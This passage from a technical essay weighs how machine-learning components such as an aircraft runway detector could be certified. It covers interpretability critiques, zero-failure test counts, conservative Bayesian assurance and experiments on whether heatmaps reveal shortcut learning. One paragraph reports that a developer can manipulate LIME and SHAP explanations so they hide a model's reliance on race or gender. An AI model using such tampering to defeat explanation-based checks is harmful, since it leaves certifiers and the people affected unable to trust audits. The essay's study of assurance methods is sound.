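Some explanations have equal detection and false-alarm rates. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two heatmaps for the same photograph, one of the evidence that it contains a Siberian husky and one of the evidence that it contains a flute. They look essentially the same, since such maps tend to highlight edges whichever object they are for. Someone who saw only the husky map might think the model had looked at the right things. Rudin points out that the maps could be identical even for a model that is always wrong.

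Rudin objects more generally to explaining a complex model with a second, simpler one that imitates it. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. One that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in the remaining cases, and people cannot tell which those are. Even when the two models agree, they may reach their answers in different ways. When something goes wrong, engineers must troubleshoot both models.

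Rudin concludes from this that developers should build models people can read from the start, instead of judging black boxes by performance. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, draws on more than 130 factors. On data from one Florida county, a list of three rules using only age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped Rudin's team much more, because it led them to errors in the data.

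Rudin considers a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Rudin's examples use tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, and Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. The stricter rule might therefore never affect a runway detector, but the weaker one would show how much accuracy an interpretable detector would lose, a figure that Durand and colleagues leave out.

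The objection to imitations is weaker against an explanation taken from the network's own parameters. The formula for y₁ in the toy network is exact, and anyone can check it. For a larger network, an applicant who offered such an explanation as evidence would have to include the results of altering the neurons it describes. Otherwise, the certifier would not know the explanation's detection rate.

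### Certifying a repair

When conventional software fails, investigators can often work backwards to the step that went wrong. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want investigators to be able to do the same with machine learning, partly because it would help settle who is liable. They compare explaining a model to inspecting a structure, since an engineer learns more from an inspection than from the structure's record so far. They concede that a perfect model would not need explaining, but regard such a model as utopian.

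If a system is repaired after an accident, passing its original tests again is weak evidence that the fault has gone, because it had already passed them before the accident. The developer needs new tests aimed at the cause. Delseny and colleagues add that investigators must also identify all the other situations in which the failure could occur, and that this is hard because the training algorithm created the fault internally.

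Suppose a detector misses a runway when the sun is low. The developer adds low-sun images and retrains, and the new version handles them well. If the cause was a long shadow across the runway markings, the detector may still fail at noon when a tall building shades them. An engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can usually list what depends on it, but retraining can change parameters throughout the network, so the developer also has to check that the new version does no worse in situations the old one handled.

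Investigators can learn a good deal about the cause without examining the model's inner layers. Because the certified model is frozen, they can replay the images from the accident, remove the glare from one copy and the shadow from another, and see which change lets the model detect the runway again. This experiment may be enough to design the repair and the new tests. It is less useful for finding the scope of the failure, because investigators have to guess which other scenes might cause it.

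An account of the inner layers could help engineers find other possible causes of the same fault, which replaying the images cannot do. If the shadow activated a neuron that suppresses the detection of runway edges, engineers could search their archive for other images that activate the same neuron. They might find wet patches or tyre marks that nobody had connected with the accident, and test the repaired detector on those too. Durand and colleagues accept this use of explanation in accident investigations. But a repaired detector needs approval before it flies again, so what the investigators learn about the fault becomes part of the certification evidence, unless the authority is willing to rely on a large new set of test flights or ban a wide range of landing approaches instead.

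## System-level testing: a runway detector, and how many tests a failure rate needs

Black-box tests can support a claimed failure probability only if there are enough of them and they represent real use. Durand and colleagues quantify both conditions in a worked example. They allowed their runway detector to miss the runway on at most one approach in 10,000, their limit for assurance level C, and estimated its actual miss rate without examining its inner layers.

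### The detector and its data

The detector is a standard image-recognition network, Keypoint R-CNN, already trained on large public photo collections. Xwing's engineers trained it further to draw a box around a runway, locate the runway's corners and give a confidence score. They discarded any detection that scored below 0.7.

| Use of the images | Flights | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Training, real | 45 | 23,442 |
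| Training, synthetic | none | 5,000 |
| Validation, real | 10 | 4,067 |
| Certification test, real | 9 | 3,488 |

The engineers used the validation images to decide which version of the network to keep, so the final model's scores on those images are probably slightly too high. Its average precision was 0.89 for boxes and 0.99 for corners, where 1 is perfect. Durand and colleagues give no failure count for the 3,488 certification images, and their failure probability comes from simulated images instead.

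### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

A decent detector seldom fails, so if a tester picks runway approaches at random, nearly all the tests will be successes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that searches for failures, then corrects its estimate of the failure probability for the bias this search introduces. Moss is also an author of the Xwing paper.

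For the runway detector, two numbers describe each test: the glide slope (the angle at which the aircraft descends) and the distance to the runway. The tester also supplies an operating model, which states how likely each combination is in real use. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This cheap statistical model predicts the chance of failure at every combination of angle and distance, and how uncertain each prediction is. It assumes that neighbouring combinations tend to give similar results.
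2. Choose three new combinations. One lies where the prediction is most uncertain, one lies on the predicted border between success and failure, and one comes from the region where the model predicts failure. All three choices favour combinations that are likely in real use, although this preference fades for the first two as the rounds go on.
3. Render an image of each combination in X-Plane, a flight simulator, and record whether the detector finds the runway.
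4. Add the three results to the data and fit the model again.

After the last round, the fitted model stands in for the detector. It labels each point on a 500-by-500 grid of combinations as a success or a failure, which takes almost no computing. The estimated failure probability is the share of the operating model's total weight on points labelled as failures.

Moss and colleagues first tried this on invented problems with known answers. One had a failure region shaped like the runway detector's. After 999 tests, the estimate was within 0.7% of the true value, while four simpler ways of choosing the tests gave errors of 26% to 58%. Plain random sampling produced no estimate even with about 250,000 tests.

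The runway detector failed on 571 of the 999 simulated images. Random draws from the operating model would have produced about six failures. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, which is 58 times the number in the level C limit.

Durand and colleagues report the same figure from a much shorter run. They stopped after 33 rounds, or 99 images, so that the detector would miss the limit and they could show what an applicant might do next. But stopping early only makes an estimate less precise. In the longer run by Moss and colleagues, the estimate had settled after just over 400 images, so there is no sign that more rounds would have brought the detector within the limit.

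### What the estimate depends on

The two papers report the same figure, which is odd because their operating models differ. Both centre the glide slope on 3 degrees, but Moss and colleagues use a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and Durand and colleagues use 0.3. Approaches more than one degree too steep or too shallow therefore make up about 5% of real use in the first paper and 0.09% in the second. Distances beyond 2 nautical miles make up about 5% in the first and 18% in the second. Neither paper explains why the figures match.

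Neither team fitted its operating model to flight records. Moss and colleagues stress that the estimate depends largely on the choice of model, and suggest learning the model from flight data. Until someone does, the estimate of 5.8 × 10⁻³ illustrates the method but doesn't measure how often the detector fails.

The two dimensions also leave out many conditions, and Moss and colleagues name roll angle, time of day, weather and different airports as possible additions. A failure that depends on something outside the chosen dimensions will appear only if the simulated scene includes it. A detector that relied on grass beside the tarmac, as in the shortcut calculation above, could pass every test if the simulator always drew grass. Adding dimensions takes much more computation, because a grid with 500 points along each of six dimensions has more than 10¹⁶ points. Moss and colleagues accept that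 the grid may not scale, and refer to other sampling methods for larger problems.

The fitted model can also miss a small failure region between tested points, which matters more as the limit gets stricter. If the detector always failed under conditions that occur on one approach in 10,000, those failures alone would reach the level C limit. Moss and colleagues give a formula for a confidence interval when a system behaves randomly, but the runway estimate treats the detector as deterministic and has no confidence interval.

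The units don't match either, because a failure in the simulation is one missed runway in one image, while the limit applies to a whole approach. The nine certification flights produced about 390 images each. If one missed image made an approach a failure, the rate per approach could be far above 5.8 × 10⁻³. But the tracking software may bridge short gaps, and if an approach failed only when the detector missed the runway for most of it, the rate could be far below 5.8 × 10⁻³. Durand and colleagues compare the per-image rate directly with the approach limit, without choosing between these definitions.

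Durand and colleagues suggest three responses to a result that misses the target. The first is to use the detector only within 2 nautical miles of the runway, where it performs well. At that distance, an aircraft on a 3-degree slope is about 640 feet up and, at 100 knots, little more than a minute from landing. It would need other guidance until then. To meet the limit, this restriction would have to remove more than 98% of the estimated failures, and they don't give an estimate for the smaller region. An applicant would also need new tests there, because a boundary chosen to exclude known failures will make the detector look better on the old tests than on new ones.

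The other responses are to improve the model using a general description of where it fails, and to fly some of the test points in a real aircraft to check the simulator.

### The zero-failure rule

How many real approaches would it take to show that the detector meets its limit? Suppose that it fails with probability p on each approach, independently of the others. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a tester sees no failures, any value of p that would make this chance smaller than 5% becomes hard to believe. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives:

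n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

At the time of the paper, the 35 piloted Cessna Caravans in Xwing's own cargo airline made more than 400 flights a week.

| Limit per approach | Approaches needed with no failures | Time at 400 approaches a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 75 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 1,400 years |
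| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 140,000 years |

A single failure raises the first figure from 30,000 to about 47,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of completing the required tests without a failure. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of meeting the limit.

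Black-box testing is therefore feasible for Level C. A detector could run in the background on ordinary cargo flights, with no control over the aircraft, while engineers compare its output with the known position of the runway. They would have to freeze the model for those 75 weeks, because retraining would restart the count. They would also need more than 30,000 approaches if many took place at the same airport in the same weather, since the detector tends to succeed or fail on such approaches together.

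The nine certification flights are far too few. Even if the detector had made no mistakes on them, and each flight counted as one independent trial, the failure rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, because 0.72⁹ is about 0.05. Counting landings instead of flights would lower this limit somewhat if some flights included several landings. Treating all 3,488 images as independent would lower it to about 0.09% per image, which is still more than eight times 10⁻⁴. But images taken a moment apart show nearly the same scene, so whatever hides the runway in one will probably hide it in the next. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for this by adding a second unknown, the chance that one failure follows another.

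A simulator can supply millions of images, but engineers still need real flights to check how well it predicts the detector's behaviour. If they flew 99 randomly chosen test points and the real result matched the simulated one every time, the same rule implies that the two could still disagree in about 3% of cases. That is far above a limit of 10⁻⁴, so the engineers would also need physical reasons to trust the simulator.

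### What became of the Xwing project

Xwing submitted its certification plan to the FAA in April 2023, according to Axios' *One startup is a big step closer to pilotless commercial cargo flights* (2023). FlightGlobal reported that the company expected certification to allow commercial cargo flights with nobody on board. The runway-detector work supplemented this FAA process.

Joby Aviation, which develops electric air taxis, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024. By then, Xwing's system had made 250 autonomous flights and more than 500 automatic landings, according to Joby's *Joby Acquires Xwing Autonomy Division, Looks Ahead to Autonomous Flight*. Military approval came before commercial approval. Daleo's *Xwing Awarded Military Airworthiness for Autonomous Cessna Caravan* describes a release that let the aircraft carry cargo for the US Air Force in unrestricted airspace.

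In September 2026 the converted Caravan flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, with several stops. Ryan's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* (2026) reported that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs and that staff on the ground supervised the flight. By then the system had logged more than 400 flights and 800 automated flight hours. Joby Aviation's *Joby Autonomous Aircraft Begins Cross-Country Tour* (2026) describes the airframe as already certified, but does not say that the FAA has certified the autonomous system. It also does not say whether the aircraft uses the runway detector.

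The flights show that the system can complete long trips, including a detour around thunderstorms, but they are much weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if one unchanged version of the software had made 400 flights without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.75% per flight, about 75 times the level C figure. More than three years after Xwing filed its plan, Joby has announced no FAA decision that would show whether the agency accepts the black-box argument.

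The FAA accepts demonstrated reliability as an element in certifying some drones. Its *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes a "durability and reliability" process in which applicants show that their aircraft are reliable, controllable and safe. The FAA set criteria for one such aircraft, Wing's Hummingbird (FAA, 2024). This is a precedent for judging a system by its performance, although a small drone can do far less damage than a Caravan.

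### Why testing alone cannot reach one in a billion

Engineers knew about the problem with very low limits long before neural networks were considered for aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could show that life-critical software meets its required failure rate. They thought running several versions of the software side by side did not solve the problem, because engineers would have to show that the versions fail independently.

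Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They pointed out that if we know only that a system has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without a failure are therefore weak evidence that the system will run for a million more.

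Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than this, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

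These arguments apply to any software, whether or not people can read it. They show that establishing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ requires evidence besides test results, but not that this evidence must explain the network's inner layers.

### Dividing the burden between components

One reply is that the network need not reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by itself. Suppose an aircraft has an accident only if the camera system and the radio guidance both fail on the same approach. If they fail independently, each with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, both will fail together about once in a billion approaches. Under the zero-failure rule, each system would then need about 95,000 approaches without a failure, which the Xwing fleet could have flown in about four and a half years.

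This result depends mostly on the assumption that the camera system and the radio guidance fail independently. If 1% of the camera system's failures had a cause that also disabled the radio guidance, both would fail on about 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ of approaches, more than 300 times the limit. Testing the pair together could expose such causes, but ruling them out would take the full 3 billion approaches.

Engineers can often give physical reasons for independence instead. For example, fog blocks a camera's view but not a radio beam. This is harder for two networks trained on similar images, because nobody has a full list of what makes either one fail. Explaining their inner layers might help by showing whether both networks depend on the same features. Engineers could also look for shared weaknesses by running both networks on the same difficult images.

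Safeguards during flight can also share the burden of assuring safety. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, examined run-time assurance and contingency management. It still found that safety assurance and certification needed significant advances, and recommended new AI-specific standards.

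### Counting evidence from before the tests

The zero-failure rule does not account for anything an assessor knew before testing. Bayesian inference can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify a prior in that much detail, yet the result depends heavily on it when tests produce few or no failures. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* warns of "dangerously unsound reasoning" for this reason.

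Conservative Bayesian inference, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes it, requires only a partial statement of the assessor's prior belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻³. Many priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the tests, and reports that level of confidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, give a formula that can be applied to the runway detector. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any tests, that the detector fails on at most one approach in 100,000. The limit is one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a failure probability of exactly 10⁻⁵, because that is the good detector most likely to fail a test. It puts the other 10% just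 above 10⁻⁴, because that is the bad detector most likely to pass. After n approaches without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the detector meets the limit is at least:

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ ÷ [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁵)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% after about 8,300 approaches, just over a quarter of the 30,000 that the zero-failure rule requires. The saving depends on how confident the assessor was at the start:

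| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 10⁻⁵ | Clean approaches needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no tests at all. The method is conservative only about what the assessor leaves unspecified, so it does not correct an overconfident starting figure. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce road testing to a feasible amount. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not by itself justify less driving. Both are right, because the saving comes from the prior evidence. The method also helps little with the strictest limits. Even if the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the failure rate is a tenth of the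 limit, demonstrating a limit of 10⁻⁹ still takes about 830 million approaches.

A failure during testing can undo the benefit. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the monitor's total failure rate, but not for each kind of failure. These assumptions allow for a good monitor that never fails in one of the two ways. If the monitor does fail in that way, then under the least favourable prior it cannot be good, so the guaranteed confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it. If the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each kind of failure, enough further successes can restore confidence.

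They also find that recording the number of failures but not their type can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the records cautiously. Engineers testing a runway detector should therefore record whether it missed a runway or reported one in the wrong place. To do this, they need to know the correct answer, but not what happened inside the network.

### Whether the prior evidence must come from the inner layers

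Salako and Muhammad list several kinds of evidence that can support an assessor's starting confidence: independent tests, robustness analyses, development and verification records, and experience with comparable systems. Experts then turn this evidence into a probability, using formal procedures meant to make their judgment easier to check and less prone to bias. None of this evidence requires anyone to explain the network's inner layers, although some robustness analyses use its parameters.

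An explanation of the inner layers could still add evidence and reduce the number of test flights needed. Suppose that an inspection of those layers wrongly flags 5% of detectors that meet the stricter target of 10⁻⁵ and catches 58% of those that don't. A clean result would then raise an assessor's confidence from 80% to 90%. As the table shows, that would save about 9,000 approaches, or some five months of flying for the Xwing fleet. This is useful, but the developer could fly the extra approaches instead. So at level C, a developer can show that a detector meets its failure probability without explaining its inner layers, provided that the test flights represent real use.

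For a limit of 10⁻⁹, the same inspection would replace about 900 million approaches, more than anyone could fly. Evidence from outside the tests is most useful where testing is impractical, and this is the best statistical reason to look inside a network. But the calculation assumes that somebody knows how often the inspection catches a detector whose failure rate is above the limit. To measure that for a target of 10⁻¹⁰, researchers would need detectors known to fail slightly more often than the target, and identifying them would take billions of tests. Development records have the same weakness, since nobody can measure how much a disciplined process lowers a failure rate that is already so small. Researchers can measure only how often an inspection finds faults that they planted themselves or that cause failures often enough for ordinary tests to confirm.

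## Experiments on whether explanation methods find faults

Researchers have tested explanation methods on both kinds of fault. Some studies start from trained networks that turned out to rely on shortcuts, while others plant a shortcut and check whether an explanation reveals it. The studies use medical images, photographs, text and tables of personal data instead of runways, and most test output-level explanations such as heatmaps.

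### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and a network in Indiana. They used the AUC to measure how well neural networks recognised pneumonia. The AUC is the chance that a neural network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect network.

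A network trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of the NIH ones, so knowing the hospital made pneumonia much easier to predict. A rule that ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861 on the combined test. Another network identified the hospital from the image alone with more than 99.9% accuracy.

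Testing on new data from Indiana exposed the fault, but a tester could have found it without that data. When Zech and colleagues tested the network on each hospital's images separately, so that recognising the hospital gave no advantage, it scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. This is still black-box testing, and it requires only a record of which hospital each image came from.

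To check the cause, they assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 at the original hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When almost all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the gap was clearly wider when the rates differed.

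Heatmaps played a small part in finding the shortcut. Zech and colleagues made them for a network that identified the hospital, not for the one that diagnosed pneumonia. The maps highlighted the metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left and right. But on average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the markers would not have removed the shortcut.

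The researchers noticed another cue only by looking through the images themselves. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used scanners from different makers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. A network identified the department correctly for all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) made more use of explanations. Several teams had reported networks that diagnosed COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays, but they had taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another, so anything that distinguished the sources would predict the diagnosis. The three researchers suspected shortcuts from the start for this reason, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where they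 worked.

DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks and tested them on X-rays from Spain, where the networks lost half of their predictive performance. The researchers looked for the cause only after seeing this drop. Their heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the image, the image's edges and the patient's shoulders. They also trained a second set of networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and looked at what these networks changed. The changes show how the two sets of images differ, but they show what the diagnostic network relies on only if that network responds to them, which it did.

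To confirm that the network used one of these cues, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. The test covers only one pair of images, but it is much better evidence that the network used the markers than a highlighted region is. It is also a black-box test, although the heatmaps had shown the researchers what to swap.

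DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such networks without explanations, because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. They found that networks could identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, in images from hospitals outside the training data. An external test might therefore miss a diagnostic network's reliance on either cue. A tester who thought of these cues could check for them by splitting the test images by sex or beam direction. But few testers would think of splitting the images by shoulder height until a heatmap had highlighted the patients' shoulders.

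Doctors sometimes already know which cue a model might use as a shortcut. For example, a collapsed lung is often treated with a chest drain, which is easier to see than the collapse. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) left out the images with drains, and performance fell on two public datasets. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* instead started from heatmaps, which highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations. It describes these only as possible shortcuts, and a heatmap alone could not confirm that the models relied on them.

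### Networks with equal scores that behave differently

Whether a network learns a shortcut can also depend on chance. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image-recognition networks with the same design, data and settings. The networks differed only in the random seed, which determines, for example, the parameters' starting values. They performed almost identically on ordinary test images, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they varied much more, averaging 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

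The same thing happened with ten networks trained to detect diabetic eye disease, which differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Their scores varied significantly more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the ordinary test.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested 15 networks that predicted kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were irrelevant to the diagnosis. The time of a test mostly reflects the hospital's routine, so a network that had learned to recognize kidney injury should have been unaffected. But predictions changed substantially, and two networks that differed only in their random seed changed by very different amounts. In a preliminary trial, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test as one trained with it.

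Stress tests exposed all of these differences without anyone inspecting the networks' inner layers, but someone has to design each stress test with a particular weakness in mind. D'Amour and colleagues say that covering the possible failures well is a major challenge. They also found that a network's result on one stress test was often a poor predictor of its result on another, so a runway detector that works in snow may still fail in haze.

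Durand and colleagues doubted that certifiers need to trace the training data, because the same data could produce many different models. D'Amour and colleagues' findings support that premise, showing that it is true even when every setting is the same. The findings also complicate another of Durand and colleagues' premises, because good test results for one network do not carry over to a retrained copy, even if both have the same score on the ordinary test. The certifier therefore has to repeat the stress tests on the exact network that will fly.

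### Heatmaps that do not depend on the network

An explanation of a network should change if the network changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, until nothing it had learned remained. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

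Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same heatmaps whether the parameters were trained or random. These heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without using a network. Plain gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel, passed both tests, and so did GradCAM, which uses activity in one of the network's last layers.

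Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Randomising just the first few layers scrambled which pixels counted for the answer and which against it, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the explanation map. The method multiplies the network's response by each pixel's value, so the picture remains visible in the map whatever the network does.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) qualified these results by showing that the outcome of the check depends on the images. It used pictures containing several objects, only one of which determined the correct label. In these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. A method that fails the check on one task may therefore be usable on another.

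*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used the check, applying it to a vision transformer, the type of network in Valentin and colleagues' landing study. The heatmaps changed a great deal when the parameters were randomised, and the paper takes this as a sign that they show what the model responds to. That conclusion is too strong, because a pattern of random dots calculated from the parameters would also change completely, and it would explain nothing. Failing the check is a good reason not to use a method to find shortcuts, but passing it does not show that the method can find them.

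### Planted shortcuts

To test whether explanations reveal shortcuts, researchers need networks with known faults. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) made such networks by altering the training images. In hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the images of all the children who had not reached puberty. They did the same with a striped pattern and with a blurred background, and repeated the experiment on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

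The researchers then tested whether each network had learned the shortcut by adding the cue to other images. They counted a network as faulty if the cue changed its answer to the matching category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10% of the time. This black-box test could establish which networks were faulty because the researchers knew which cue to add.

The table shows how closely four types of heatmap resembled a heatmap that marked only the tag, for images containing the tag. A score of 1 means the two are identical. A good method would score high for the faulty network and close to zero for the sound one, which ignored the tag.

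| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, sound network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, sound network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods marked the tag whether or not the network used it. On the dog photographs, the two cases hardly differed, and the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more when the network did not use it. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned very little about whether the network used it. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight in a heatmap.

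Adebayo and colleagues also looked at the maps for images without the tag, since an engineer who doesn't know about the tag might inspect only those. They conclude that the maps did not reveal the shortcut. But for three of the four methods, the maps from faulty and sound networks had a similarity of about 0.3 to 0.4, which they treat as weak, so the maps did differ. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure such differences and concludes that some explanations may be effective against unknown shortcuts. But an engineer usually has only one network and no copy that is known to be sound, so they could not see a difference that shows up only when the two are compared.

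TCAV, a concept-based method that uses the inner layers, did somewhat better. When the researchers tested for each fault, it detected the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, the faulty network looked the same as the sound one.

The study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among those who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3, the middle of the scale, with any of the three types tested. For the sound network, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave a median of 4. Only the group that had been warned about shortcuts and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty network, with a median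 of 2.

### Explanations that disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always try several explanation methods on the same output, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On news articles, most pairs of methods agreed on the rank of fewer than 10% of the most important words. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole regions of the image, compared with 0.001 for integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels.

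Disagreement between two methods does not prove that either is wrong, as the toy network showed, but someone has to decide which score matters. In an online study with about 25 researchers and engineers, 86% of the answers about how to settle a disagreement were either rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or some form of "I don't know". An applicant for certification could pick whichever explanation looked best, and the certifier would have no agreed reason to object.

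*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train networks so that different explanation methods agree more often. This may reduce confusion for engineers, but agreement does not show that the methods have found a network's faults, because both can miss the same shortcut. The paper presents explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging, validation and verification.

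*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some attribution methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including finding shortcuts, when applied to neural networks and other reasonably flexible models. The proof covers methods that are complete, meaning roughly that the scores add up to the output being explained, and linear, meaning that adding two models together adds their scores.

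The toy network shows how this can happen. With x₁ = 2, SHAP gives x₂ a score of −0.5 both when x₂ = 1 and when x₂ = 2.5. Yet a small increase in x₂ lowers the output y₁ in the first case and raises it in the second. An engineer couldn't tell which from the score, but could find out by increasing x₂ slightly and running the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues make the general point that once engineers have defined exactly what they want to know, running the model many times can work better than a complex attribution method.

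The theorem shows only that these methods can fail, and it does not cover attempts to work out what the inner layers compute. But it means that a certifier needs some further reason to trust a SHAP score for a particular network before accepting it as evidence about a shortcut.

These experiments all assume that the developer is honest. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed on three datasets that a developer can keep the explanations from revealing that a model decides purely by race or gender. Engineers debugging their own network have no reason to do this, but an applicant who needs approval might, so an authority that relied on such explanations would also need to guard against tampering.

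### Whether newer methods do better

Most of these experiments are several years old and provide little evidence about mechanistic interpretability. Recent work has made mechanistic interpretability more practical, but much of it measures how readable a network is, not how many faults a reader would find. The neuron studies of late 2026, for example, measured how well people or programs could describe single neurons. The two runway networks that Valentin and colleagues analysed had no planted faults.

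Dreyer and colleagues' list of neurons that match no expected concept is a more promising way to find unknown shortcuts. To learn how often the list reveals such a shortcut, researchers could repeat the experiment with 200 people, giving some of them the list instead of a heatmap. Teams that audit language models have already run blind trials with planted faults.

### Finding a fault and ruling one out

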